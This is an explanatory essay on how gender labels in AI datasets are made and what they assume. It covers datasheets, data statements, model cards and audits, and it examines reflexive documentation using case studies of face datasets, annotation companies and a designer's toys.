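# Reflexive documentation and audits as checks on gender assumptions in AI

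## Gender labels in AI data and the documents that describe them

A gender label is a value such as "female" or "male" that someone has attached to a photograph, a recording, a name or a piece of text to build or test an AI system. Developers use these labels to train systems that predict gender and to check whether other systems, such as those that recognise faces, work equally well for women and men. Creating a set of labels involves deciding which values to allow, who applies them and what happens to a person who fits none of them. People who later use the data often know little about these decisions. Since 2018 researchers have proposed several remedies. Some are documents that accompany a dataset or a trained model. Some go further and have the makers of data examine how their own position and working relations shaped it, a practice known as reflexivity. Others are audits, in which a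 tester measures how a system or dataset treats different groups.

### One photograph, from a news site to a test set

Labeled Faces in the Wild is a collection of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people, which a team based mostly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released in 2007. It is designed for pair matching, the task of determining whether two pictures of faces show the same person. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) chose the collection partly because its original documentation was so good, and reconstructed how the team made it. Their account makes it fairly easy to follow a single picture through the process, such as one of a minister leaving a meeting.

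A program crawling news articles downloaded the picture along with its caption. Face-detection software then marked part of the image as a face. A human operator confirmed that it was a face and took the minister's name from the caption. Where captions gave several versions of a name, the operator tried to use the most common one. The team cropped and resized the image to 250 by 250 pixels. In the version of the data meant for developing systems, the team randomly assigned the minister to the training set, with a probability of 0.7, or to the test set. All the pictures of one person go into the same set.

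A training set contains the examples a system learns from. A test set contains examples that developers hold back to check how the finished system handles new cases. Ciston (2025), in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, compares the training set to a student's study guide and the test set to the final exam.

At this stage the picture is labelled with a name but not a gender. Other people added the gender label years later. For a 2014 report, Hu Han and Anil Jain of Michigan State University used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to collect the age, race and perceived gender of everyone in the dataset. Three workers labelled each image. The resulting breakdown has two gender values, with 77.5% of the subjects male and 22.5% female.

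The workers chose a value for each face from a list supplied by whoever set the task. The minister had no say in the list or the choice, and nobody had told the people in the photographs that their pictures were going into a dataset. In their entry on this point, Gebru and colleagues give the number of workers per image and the percentages, but not the wording of the question or the rule for a face on which the three workers split two to one.

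*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to rebuild ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, by following its original procedure. Different thresholds for agreement between annotators produced vastly different datasets. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which clients hire workers to attach identity categories to images and expect them to do it quickly and objectively, while the workers' own standpoints influence the data.

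Developers can use gender labels in both training and testing. In training, they adjust a model until its output for a face matches the label. In testing, they count an output as correct when it agrees with the label. A common measure is the true positive rate, the share of people in a category whom the system correctly places in it. But if the labels record strangers' judgments of people's gender, this rate measures agreement with those judgments, and a system could score 100% while placing some people in a category that doesn't match how they describe themselves.

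### What a gender label can refer to

Four different things go by the name of gender in datasets, and a column headed "gender" may hold any of them.

Sex is a classification by bodily characteristics, which officials usually record at birth. Self-identified gender is the gender a person states for themselves, so the only way to collect it is to ask. Gender expression is how a person presents, through clothes, hair, voice or manner. Perceived gender is what an observer or a system attributes to someone from appearance, voice, name or text. All four match for many people, but when they differ, a dataset that records one of them can be wrong about the rest.

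A photograph shows at most a person's gender expression, and an annotator records the gender they perceive. Researchers sometimes acknowledge this limit. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), crowdworkers assigned people in photographs a binary gender expression label, and the researchers warned that this label might not match a person's gender identity.

A normative assumption is a belief about how people are or ought to be that developers build into a system as if it were fact. Such a belief may be true, or close enough to true for the system's purpose, and developers may hold it knowingly. Asking a stranger to mark the person in a photograph as "male" or "female" assumes at least that everyone belongs to one of two groups and that an onlooker can tell which. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use,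 calls the second assumption an oversimplification. Another common assumption is cisnormativity, the belief that everyone's gender matches the sex recorded at their birth.

### Datasheets

Gebru and six colleagues, from universities and companies including Google and Microsoft, took the idea of a datasheet from electronics. A capacitor's datasheet gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They proposed that every dataset come with a similar document, in which its makers answer a standard list of questions. They circulated a first draft in March 2018 and published a revised version with 57 numbered questions in December 2021.

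The proposal is meant mainly for people who make datasets and people who consider using them. It aims to get the makers to reflect carefully on their work, including their underlying assumptions and the risks, and to give potential users enough information to make an informed choice. Gebru and colleagues also mention policymakers, consumer advocates and the people whose data is in the dataset as possible readers.

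The questions fall into seven parts, which roughly follow the life of a dataset.

| Part | What the makers set down |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, for what task, and who paid |
| Composition | What the items are, how many there are, what labels they carry, and whether the data sorts people into groups such as age or gender |
| Collection process | How they obtained the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people concerned knew and consented |
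| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they did to the raw data, and whether they kept a copy of it |
| Uses | What people have used the dataset for, and what nobody should use it for |
| Distribution | Who will receive it, by what route and under what licence |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it, how they will correct errors, and what happens to old versions |

The first aim depends on timing, so makers should read all the questions before they collect anything, then answer each part as they reach that stage, while they can still change course. The same aim is why Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the process, since a program could count the images without anyone having to think about them.

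The designers tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, then reworded questions to discourage yes/no answers. They also broke up a section on legal and ethical considerations and spread its material through the other sections, because teams tended to avoid those questions when they were grouped together. So the designers already knew that people could fill in the form without reflecting much.

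Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not verify what is in a dataset or demonstrate construct validity, which means that a label measures what it is supposed to measure. The makers of a face dataset could truthfully state that annotators judged gender from photographs, but this would not show that gender is visible in photographs. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021) also criticizes datasheets and similar frameworks for generally giving no guidance on how to put into words the values that shape a dataset. This criticism is fair because reflection on assumptions is part of the stated purpose of datasheets, but most of the questions are about facts.

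### Data statements, model cards and audits

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, made a similar proposal for language data, addressed to policymakers as well as technologists. A data statement describes whose speech or writing a dataset contains, so that developers and users can judge how far results will carry over to other people. It covers the speakers, the annotators who labelled their words and, less formally, the curators who decided what to include. It should report gender, among other characteristics, for both speakers and annotators, since Bender and Friedman argue that annotators' social position affects how they perceive what they label. The full statement appears with the dataset, and every later paper that uses the dataset includes a summary of 60 to 100 words.

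Under the 2018 proposal, makers ideally write the data statement at or near the time they create the dataset. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out 17 elements in the current version, *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, and recommend drafting as many as possible before collecting any data. This is partly to save labour, since people who wait until after publication have often forgotten why they made their choices. McMillan-Major and Bender also advise makers to consult communities early about which demographic categories are appropriate, and to state openly when they do not know something.

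A model card describes a trained model, and developers publish it when they release the model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They intended it for readers ranging from developers choosing between models to people affected by a model's decisions. The core of the card is a set of test results for separate groups and for combinations of groups, such as older men.

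Mitchell and colleagues' sample card, for a system that detects smiles, also shows how a gender category can change during a project. The test pictures came from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which third-party annotators had judged gender by looks. The data labeled people "male" or "not male", which Mitchell and colleagues reported as male and female. They noted that testing across a spectrum of genders needed further work. Even with these rough labels, the test showed that the system missed men's smiles more often than women's. For other projects, they recommend labels that people have given themselves, or else labels clearly marked as perceived.

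Model cards were introduced when most models did one narrow task. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting test results, notes that the original guidance predates today's general-purpose systems and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations.

In a quantitative audit, an auditor runs a systematic test on an existing dataset or system and compares the results between groups. Auditors can often do this without the makers' help. The best-known example for gender is *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of commercial gender classifiers. Makers, regulators, customers and the public can all use the results of audits. Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed model cards, suggested third-party audits as a complement to them, because a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty.

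However, an auditor needs gender labels to compare results for women and men. Gebru and colleagues similarly note that identifying unwanted bias in a dataset often requires demographic labels that its makers lack, sometimes for privacy reasons.

### The argument in five steps

The case for documenting gender labels rests on five premises, any of which could be false. If each had a four-in-five chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three.

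1. Labels rest on choices. Someone decided on the values, the annotators and the rule for assigning a person to a category, and a different reasonable decision would have produced different labels. This is false if any competent person would have ended up with the same ones.
2. The choices go unrecorded. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, report this for most of the 92 face databases they examined. It is false wherever makers already write down their reasons.
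3. Recording the choices makes people notice them. This is false if makers fill in the form by rote, or if nobody reads it.
4. Noticing changes decisions. A maker might add a category, ask people directly or drop the label, and a user might pick another dataset. This is false if deadlines, costs or a client's instructions settle the matter anyway.
5. Changed decisions reduce harm. This is false if the new labels misdescribe people just as badly, or if dropping gender labels hides unequal error rates that nobody can then measure.

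The argument for audits depends on fewer of these premises. A test that reveals unequal error rates can get people's attention even if the makers never wrote anything down, so documentation doesn't have to work for audits to be worthwhile. The argument still requires the last two premises, that somebody acts on the result and that the action helps.

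## What gender labels assume

According to sociologists, people in Western countries have traditionally assumed that there are two genders, that nobody can change theirs, and that the body shows which one a person is. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) looked for these assumptions in 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, the branch of computer vision that tries to identify people's gender from images. The papers were published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading pattern-recognition journals and conferences.

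Keyes found that 55 of the 58 papers (94.8%) treated gender as having two values, 42 (72.4%) treated it as unchangeable and 35 (60.3%) treated it as physiological. Of the 28 papers that were mainly about gender recognition, 23 treated gender as physiological. The other 30 used gender only to test a more general method, so they had less reason to discuss what it was, and 12 did so.

The count of papers that use two gender values is more reliable than the count of papers that treat gender as unchangeable. Anyone can check the first against a paper's list of labels, but the second often depends on interpretation, and Keyes did all the reading alone. For example, Keyes cites a paper that grouped gender with age and race as "biological traits", and takes this to mean traits that their holder cannot alter. That reading is plausible, but one phrase is weak evidence for it. Most papers outside the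 72.4% didn't discuss whether gender can change. The finding about two values has held up well. According to *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), most gender-recognition tools still output either "male" or "female".

A fourth assumption, which Keyes did not count, is that male is the default and female the special case. A dataset's makers can drop one of these assumptions and keep the others. Each is wrong about a different group of people.

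### Two values

A non-binary person is someone whose gender is not simply man or woman. If a system can output only "man" or "woman", every output is wrong for that person, and better training won't help.

Some dataset makers have loosened the binary scheme a little. The documentation of RAF-DB, a collection of faces for studying emotion, lists 5% of its gender labels as "unsure". This label suggests that the person has one of the two genders and the annotators couldn't tell which. IBM's Diversity in Faces gave each image a gender score between 0 and 1 as well as a binary label. A score of 0.5 places a face halfway between male and female, which is not what most non-binary people mean by "non-binary".

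Adding a third gender option doesn't help much if strangers still do the labelling. Human annotators of FACET, a set of photographs, could choose "nonbinary" but did so for fewer than 1% of people. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, give this as one reason for keeping to two genders, and they are right that nothing in a picture reliably shows that a person is non-binary. This problem goes away when dataset makers can ask people directly. Common Voice, a public collection of recordings, let voice donors choose only "female" or "male" in its 2021 English release. By early 2024 the choices were "female/feminine", "male/masculine", "transgender", "non-binary" and "don't wish to say". This list is still awkward for a trans woman who can pick only one option, because two of them are true of her.

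### A category that never changes

Suppose a dataset contains two photographs of the same woman, one from before her transition and one from after. Annotators who judge each picture separately may well mark the earlier one "male" and the later one "female". The Indian Movie Face Database instead took actors' genders from the film website IMDb, a method that would give both pictures whichever gender the site currently lists.

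A dataset maker who noticed that one person had two different gender labels might correct this as an error. The MORPH team, whose face dataset is drawn from public records, did something like this for race. They found 33 people with inconsistent entries and resolved some of them by labeling all of a person's images with the race recorded on at least half. The same rule for gender would erase a person's gender transition from the data.

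It isn't obvious how to label the gender of a trans woman in photos taken before and after she transitioned. Some trans people would say that their gender was always the same and only other people's perception of it changed. In that case, "female" is correct for both photos as self-identified gender, while "male" may be correct for the earlier one as perceived gender. A single "gender" column can't hold both answers, so someone has to decide which kind of gender it records.

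Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 92 face databases and found only one that discussed transgender people. Its makers collected images of faces over the course of hormone treatment to test whether software could still match them. They defined a transgender person as someone who changes gender through hormone therapy, specifically from male to female. They accepted that gender can change, but still assumed there are only two genders and tied the change to the body. Their definition leaves out trans men and trans people who take no hormones.

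### Gender that shows in the body

Software that sorts speakers by pitch detects a hormonal history, which goes along with gender for most people but not all. People who have gone through a testosterone puberty tend to have longer and thicker vocal cords, and so deeper voices. Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) point out in *Beyond the binary* that this group includes most cisgender men (men whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth), some trans women, many trans men and many non-binary people.

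This assumption fails transgender people. In 2018 Foad Hamidi and two colleagues interviewed 13 of them, including three technology designers, about automatic gender recognition. The abstract on the University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity + Algorithms* page reports overwhelmingly negative attitudes towards the technology, and doubt that software could accurately recognise something as subjective as gender.

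The problem also arises in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text. In *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) found papers that dismissed the sentence "he gave birth" as "meaningless" or "nonsensical". The sentence is unusual but can be true, since some trans men give birth. Several other papers measured gender with lists of words assumed to be gendered by definition, including "uterus" and "testosterone".

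A system can pick up this assumption without anyone labelling anything. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) gave 16 language models sentence openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and calculated the probability each model gave to endings such as "a man", "a woman" and "nonbinary". Most models linked "man" and "woman" to the matching sex characteristics, and larger models did so more strongly. Some gave unrelated nouns for non-human things a higher probability than "nonbinary" or "transgender". These associations come from ordinary text, so no annotator made a choice that a datasheet could report. This limits what records of labelling can achieve, especially now that many systems are built on language models.

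### Male by default

Scheuerman and colleagues report that PubFig, a set of photographs of public figures, had two gendered labels, "male" and "attractive woman", but no label for "female" or "attractive man".

Part of this has an innocent explanation. A yes-or-no attribute needs only one name, so an engineer who picks "male" can treat "no" as female. CelebA does this with "male" and "not male". This saves a column but defines women by what they are not. Saving a column does not explain the label "attractive woman". A woman the crowdworkers did not find attractive would have no label in this scheme. A non-binary person marked "no" for "male" would presumably count as a woman.

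The default can also be reversed, with women treated as the group worth measuring. Keyes noticed several papers that proposed software for counting the women who walk into shops, and none that proposed counting the men. Examples like these are suggestive, but neither Keyes nor Scheuerman and colleagues counted how often papers make this assumption, so there is much less evidence for it than for the assumption that gender has two values.

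### How far the labels depend on choices

The premise that labels depend on choices is weakest for perceived gender in clear photographs, where labellers agree more than critics of gender labels tend to acknowledge. Girrbach and colleagues asked two people to label 648 images that their software had already classified. When a person and the software both labelled an image male or female, they always agreed. They differed over images that the people called "unclear" or "mixed" (showing people of different genders). The two people often disagreed with each other about race, however.

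Nearly all the face databases that Scheuerman and colleagues studied also used the same two gender categories. The databases had no consistent scheme for race. One had only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", while another had "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian".

But agreement of this kind shows only that labellers share a convention. Dataset designers make the choices earlier, when they decide whether to record perceived gender, which values to permit and how to handle unclear cases. Common Voice changed its list of values between releases, so a donor who had to choose "female" or "male" in 2021 could choose "non-binary" in 2024. The premise therefore holds, though in a modest form. A different reasonable decision would leave most people's labels unchanged, but it could change or remove the labels of trans and non-binary people and of anyone whose gender strangers often misread.

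### What the makers of face databases wrote down

Scheuerman and colleagues reviewed 277 papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019 to find databases that researchers had used. They then examined papers, websites, slides and other documentation for 92 image databases. Thirty-four of the databases contained no information about race or gender, and another 25 gave only overall figures, such as the percentage of women. The remaining 33 labelled individual images, all by gender and 15 also by race.

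Only 4 of the 33 gave a source for their gender categories or described how the labelling was done. For race, 6 of 15 did. A citation or a sentence about who did the labelling was enough to count.

The count of four may be slightly strict. Scheuerman and colleagues quote the makers of another database, 10k US Adult Faces, who had twelve crowdworkers rate each face on attributes including gender. They also mention the use of IMDb for the Indian Movie Face Database. Adding both would bring the total to 6 of 33, still under a fifth.

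Lack of time or space is a poor excuse for not documenting what "female" meant or who had decided it, because the datasets' makers described lighting, image quality and camera angles at length. They evidently thought that users of the data would need those details but not the ones about gender.

PubFig and Family101, a collection of family photographs, describe their labelling but give no source for the categories. PubFig used three crowdworkers for each labelling job and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This removes the faces that people find hard to classify, so the finished data makes gender look easier to see than it is.

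The two best-documented databases were Diversity in Faces and the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), the set of politicians' photographs that Buolamwini and Gebru assembled for *Gender Shades*. They labeled each politician's gender using the person's name, appearance, and title, such as "Mr" or "Ms". Titles are better evidence than a face because politicians can usually choose how they are addressed. For Diversity in Faces, IBM's team combined software estimates with crowdworkers' judgments. Both teams explained their categories and used binary gender labels, which they acknowledged as a limitation.

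Buolamwini and Gebru had a good reason to use only the labels "male" and "female" in PPB, because the commercial products they wanted to test could give only those two answers. PPB's documentation explains this, so a reader can judge whether the reason applies to some other use. For most of the 33 databases, a reader can't do this.

### What language and speech researchers mean by gender

Devinney and colleagues examined whether and how 176 papers on gender bias in language technology defined gender, and what the papers used as evidence of it, such as pronouns, first names or pairs of words like "king" and "queen". They collected 126 of the papers in mid-2020, mainly from earlier bibliographies, and later drew a random sample of 50 from newer papers published in 2020 and 2021.

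Sanchez and colleagues have since done a similar count for speech research. They read 107 papers on sex or gender published at Interspeech, a large annual conference, from 2013 to 2023.

| Review | Papers | Only two gender categories | No clear definition of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyes, gender recognition, 1995–2017 | 58 | 55 (95%) | Not counted |
| Devinney and colleagues, language, up to mid-2020 | 126 | 118 (94%) | 62 (49%) |
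| Devinney and colleagues, language, 2020–21 | 50 | 41 (82%) | 24 (48%) |
| Sanchez and colleagues, speech, 2013–2023 | 107 | 92 (86%) | 79 (74%) |

The two language samples came from different search methods, so the fall from 94% to 82% may not be a real trend. Even if it is, the share of papers without a clear definition barely changed. Sanchez and colleagues saw signs of improvement in 2023, but most papers that year still had no definition or only two categories. They also found that 86 of the 107 papers did not distinguish sex from gender, a distinction that matters a good deal in research on the human voice.

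Researchers increasingly acknowledge the problem. The share of papers that acknowledged that gender is not binary without changing their methods rose from about a fifth in Devinney and colleagues' earlier sample to about a third in the later one. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of bias research, found that 114 of the 138 papers that considered only two genders mentioned this as a limitation. Many researchers are therefore aware of the assumption.

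Researchers who explain why they use two gender categories often give thin reasons. In Devinney and colleagues' survey, one paper followed "the literature", and another used two categories "to be compatible with existing datasets". These reasons are circular. Researchers use two categories because the datasets have two, and people who build new datasets use two so that researchers can compare results, without anyone having to argue that two is the right number.

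A proper definition of gender can be short. In one paragraph, *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) defines "gender" as the category a model attributes to an imaginary writer, lists the permitted values as girl, boy and non-binary, and states that the study makes no claims about biological sex.

### When two categories are enough

Defenders of two-value labels can reply that every dataset simplifies and that two categories are adequate for some purposes. Dong and Wang (2026) make the best version of this argument in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, while accepting most of what the critics say. They argue that predicting someone's gender is always illegitimate to some degree, because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, but that a measurement that relies on such predictions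 can still be valid.

An employer who discriminates against women when reading résumés sees applicants' names, not their gender identities. A woman called Alex may escape the discrimination because the employer takes her for a man. To measure this bias, a researcher needs to record perceived gender, the gender employers infer from each name, rather than how applicants identify. If employers sort names into two groups, two categories may be the right number.

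Two gender categories can also be adequate when the data used for comparison has only two. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares a language model's associations for 15 occupations with official US employment statistics, which count women and men. A third category in the model's results would have no counterpart in those statistics.

Large data audits are a similar case. Girrbach and colleagues used software to label the gender of people in nearly 200 million images from LAION-400M, a collection of pictures and captions from the web. They found that content about crime was disproportionately associated with men, and that counts of how often each gender appears alongside particular words in the captions could predict 60–70% of the gender bias in two models trained on the data. The researchers could not have asked everyone pictured for their gender,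 and the results are useful.

A hypothetical example shows both the strength of the reply and its limit. Suppose a system works for 90% of men, 80% of women and 40% of non-binary people, and that 1% of the people under each label, "man" or "woman", are in fact non-binary. An audit using only those two labels would report that the system works for 89.5% of men and 79.6% of women. The reported gap of 9.9 points is close to the true gap of 10, but the audit would not reveal that the system fails most non-binary people.

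Errors in the labels can do more damage to the comparison. Keyes describes a study in which software guessed the gender of Twitter users from their profile pictures. Its guesses matched the self-descriptions of 82% of users who used words like "wife" or "mom", and 86% of those who used words like "husband" or "dad". If the software put everyone else in the opposite category, and its errors were unrelated to the outcome being measured, an auditor using these labels would measure a real gap of ten points between equal numbers of women and men as about seven, and so understate the discrimination.

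Dong and Wang defend inferring gender only under strict conditions. They say researchers should do it only when they can't reasonably get the information another way, and only to describe groups or to argue for structural change. Researchers should also define the label narrowly, for example as the gender that recruiters perceive from a résumé. This defence doesn't justify deciding an individual's gender at a bathroom door, a use that papers in Keyes's review proposed.

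The reply mostly doesn't help with studying discrimination against trans and non-binary people, as Dong and Wang acknowledge when they call for other methods. It also doesn't address what happens when people reuse labels for new purposes. Hu Han and Anil Jain added gender labels to Labeled Faces in the Wild seven years after its release, and anyone who uses them now may have different aims. Girrbach and colleagues try to prevent this by releasing their labels only on request and ruling out surveillance and commercial profiling. Two categories may be adequate for one purpose and not for another, so anyone who reuses the labels needs to know what they were made for and what limits apply to their use.

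## Reflexivity and how it differs from disclosure

Dataset makers can disclose only what they know. A team that has always sorted faces into "male" and "female" may have nothing to disclose about that choice, because nobody on the team remembers making it. Reflexivity is an attempt to uncover such choices.

*Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021) defines reflexivity as "a collective consideration of social and intellectual factors that lead to praxis", where praxis means what people do in their work. For a gender label, these factors include who had the authority to set the categories and what computer vision engineers take for granted about faces. Other writers use the word more loosely, and *QUINTA* (2025), a proposal for reflexive data science, cites a complaint that scholars have defined it poorly. *QUINTA* also distinguishes reflection, which can be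 a passing thought, from reflexivity, in which researchers return to the same questions throughout a project.

Suppose a company labels selfies by gender. Its staff could write several quite different things about the label "female".

| Practice | What it involves | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Telling outsiders the facts | "Three workers judged each face, and we kept the majority answer." |
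| Private introspection | One person examining their own habits of mind | "I noticed that I was going by hair length." |
| Positionality statement | Researchers describing their own standpoint | "We are two women and two men, all computer scientists." |
| Reflexivity | The people involved examining together what shaped the label | "The client chose the two values. Workers could report a bad picture but not a bad category, and we had never asked why." |

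Most readers of AI research will have seen a positionality statement, a practice that *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) traces to feminist theories of knowledge. These theories hold that what people know is tied to who they are, and that marginalised people get less credit for their knowledge than they deserve. Some statements barely apply this idea. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a study of AI in phones and wearables, the researchers describe themselves as "two males and two females" from several parts of Europe and add that their position may have influenced their methods. They don't name any choice that a different team would have made differently, so the information is of little use to readers.

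A better statement can leave out personal identity. In *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), the researchers write that they value deploying systems over inventing new algorithms, that many in AI disagree, and that universities like theirs mostly reward publication. Readers who don't share these priorities know where to discount the conclusions. *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines* (2025) treats positionality statements as one part of a larger process, which seems right.

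### Labelling faces in Sofia

Miceli and colleagues based their proposal on fieldwork at two companies that label images for other firms. Both companies deliberately hire people from marginalised groups. "Emérita", in Buenos Aires, had about 200 data workers, including young people from slums, and paid the minimum wage. "Action Data", in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 contractors, refugees from the Middle East whom it paid by the picture or annotation. (Both names are pseudonyms.)

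The researchers observed work at both sites in mid-2019 and used thirty interviews. Sixteen were in-depth interviews with workers and managers at the two companies, and fourteen were expert interviews, including some with managers of labelling companies in Kenya, India and Iraq and some with computer vision practitioners in Germany, Spain and the United States. The fieldwork mainly covered general work practices, and Miceli and colleagues don't claim that their findings hold for the whole industry.

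*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020), an earlier study of the same two companies, describes a Sofia project that involved gender labels. A local computer vision firm was building a face recognition system and ordered labels for pictures like those on people's phones. The firm emailed a short set of instructions. Annotators were to draw a box around each face and record the person's sex ("male or female"), an age group and one of seven ethnicities. The age groups were baby, "boy or girl", "man or woman", and "old man or old woman", so annotators recorded gender twice for everyone except babies.

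The researcher pressed the annotators on how they could tell. The question surprised Ali, who managed the project. "It's not difficult, it's easy!" he said, and he recalled that no annotator had brought him a problem. The company's founder said that if anyone had been unsure, the company would have asked the client, whose interpretation it usually follows.

This is a plausible account of how choices about gender go unrecorded without anyone hiding them. The annotators didn't notice they were making a choice, and the company saw no reason to question a customer. But many of the Sofia interviews took place in limited English, and Miceli and colleagues note that some people oversimplified their answers. Some annotators may have had doubts they couldn't easily express or preferred not to mention at work.

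### Four obstacles to writing things down

Miceli and colleagues found four obstacles to documentation. One is that when several organisations make a dataset together, the most powerful one decides what to record. An intern assessing Action Data's social impact thought the company would document more "if the customer demands it", but had never heard of a customer who did. Clients also regard details of their products as confidential, which discourages contractors from keeping or sharing records.

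A second obstacle is that companies keep records for their own purposes. They save instructions and corrections to train new staff and to prove in a dispute that they did what the client ordered. Neither purpose requires a record of why the client asked for "male or female".

The third obstacle is time. An engineer in Barcelona said he couldn't drop his deadlines to write documentation. An analyst at Emérita said that when a client buys eighty hours of work, spending twenty of them on documentation is "just not profitable".

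Finally, records can be hard to find or understand. At Emérita, a project's objectives might be in three documents, and staff often didn't know whether somebody had already written down what they needed. Action Data's founder had heard many complaints that workers with little English weren't reading the training documents, and even a thoughtful essay about gender categories would not help such workers much.

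### Bourdieu's three levels

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that researchers bring three kinds of hidden assumption to their work, which come from their social position, the habits of their discipline, and the stance of a detached observer. Miceli and colleagues propose that people who make data examine all three. For example, they could examine the assumptions behind the label "female" on one selfie from the Sofia project.

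Social position covers class, gender and ethnicity, but Miceli and colleagues are most interested in where people stand in relation to each other. An annotator who doubted the two categories could ask Ali, who could ask the founder, who could ask the client. Raising the doubt would take unpaid time and might annoy a customer. So a reflexive record would show who set the categories, who could object and whether anyone did. Miceli and colleagues suggest questions for this in their 2020 study, such as whose product the labels serve, whose reasoning is behind the categories and who settled disagreements.

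The habits of computer vision also shaped the label. Engineers who build classifiers want categories that don't overlap, and they call the labels "ground truth". Someone from another field might have asked why the client needed gender at all, since a face recognition system has to tell people apart and two women can look very different. The client may have had a good reason, such as comparing error rates between women and men, but the instructions that Miceli and colleagues reproduce don't include one.

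Bourdieu's third level is the scholar's habit of describing society as if from outside it. In data work, this means treating "female" as something already in the picture, when a client and an annotator assigned the label. A more careful entry would be "an annotator, choosing from two options, judged this face to be female". Ali showed the same habit when he zoomed in on the skin around a person's eyes to show that the person's age was obvious and said, "Everything is clear!"

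Some levels are more useful than others for gender labels. Calling a label "perceived gender" already corrects most of the third error. The first level adds more, because most documentation omits information about who could object.

### The argument against datasheets

Miceli and colleagues think that datasheets are helpful but insufficient. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Makers can truthfully answer the question about subpopulations by stating that the dataset identifies people by gender.
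2. This answer leaves out why they chose those categories and what the categories assume.
3. Stating who made the dataset, and what the workers earned, likewise leaves out who could overrule whom.
4. People rarely write down what seems self-evident to them, so makers won't volunteer the missing information.
5. Documentation therefore requires reflexivity first.

The first premise is a little unfair because Miceli and colleagues quote only the beginning of the question. Gebru and colleagues go on to ask how the dataset's makers identified the groups and how large each group is. A full answer for the Sofia data would reveal that annotators judged sex from faces.

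But the second premise still holds, because the client could describe in full detail how the procedure works without giving any reason for having two categories. Miceli and colleagues make this point about race and mention gender only alongside it. It may apply even more to gender, because a team that sees the same two categories in nearly every face database has less reason to think of them as a choice. The third premise is also correct, although Gebru and colleagues do ask on whose behalf the makers created the dataset.

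Gebru and colleagues would dispute the fourth premise. They designed the datasheet to make people reflect on their assumptions. They don't regard their list of questions as complete, and expect teams to modify it. They also advise teams making datasets about people to consult specialists in other disciplines, such as anthropologists, who are used to collecting demographic information. A team that followed all this advice would do much of what Miceli and colleagues want.

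A form can also ask for reasons directly. Miceli and colleagues compared six proposed or completed forms of documentation. One covered the reasons for the labelling categories, and one covered the hierarchies people worked in. Adding a question on each to the datasheet would be enough if missing reasons were the whole problem.

The disagreement is about whether a form can make people doubt something they find obvious. Miceli and colleagues think this takes intensive effort with other people. The Sofia project fits neither side well. Ali remained sure even when a researcher stood next to him and repeatedly asked how he could be sure, which is a stronger prompt than any form.

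So reflexivity does not have to come first. Makers who have never questioned their categories can still record useful facts, such as who did the labelling, and somebody else can then question the categories. The two proposals are also hard to compare fairly, because datasheets are a list of questions that anyone can try out and criticise, while Miceli and colleagues offered a framework in 2021 and left practical guidelines and tests in real workplaces for later.

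### Three toys

*Reflexive Data Curation* (Arzberger, Lupetti and Giaccardi, 2024) describes in detail how a designer, Anne Arzberger, examined her own gender labels. She set out to make three toys that mix what people associate with boys and with girls. She trained AI systems on her own ideas of masculine and feminine, partly to find out what those ideas were.

While designing a cross between a robot and a doll, Arzberger collected pictures of toys, tools, buildings and art and quickly sorted them into "masculinity" and "femininity". She was surprised by how easily she could assign a gender to a building. She used the pictures to train Teachable Machine, a web tool that learns to classify images. She then tested her sketches on it and kept revising them to bring the scores closer to 50% for each category. A masculine body with a feminine head scored 34% masculine and 66% feminine. When she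 tested physical prototypes, a cape was less ambiguous than she had intended, which made her question why she had added it.

The second toy was a cross between a dinosaur and a unicorn. Arzberger chose about 100 pictures each of dinosaur and unicorn soft toys, picking dinosaurs with dark colours or spikes and unicorns in colours such as pink. She added altered copies of these pictures and used the enlarged set to adapt an image generator. She then studied its pictures of creatures partway between the two, and sewed a toy with dinosaur features in feminine colours and unicorn features in darker, bluish ones.

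For the third, she trained a generator on toy drills and then briefly on toy hairdryers. The resulting objects still looked as if a child could hold and point them, but their purpose was no longer clear. She also tried adding glass vases, which she associated with fragility and femininity. The pictures conveyed neither, so she went back to the hairdryers.

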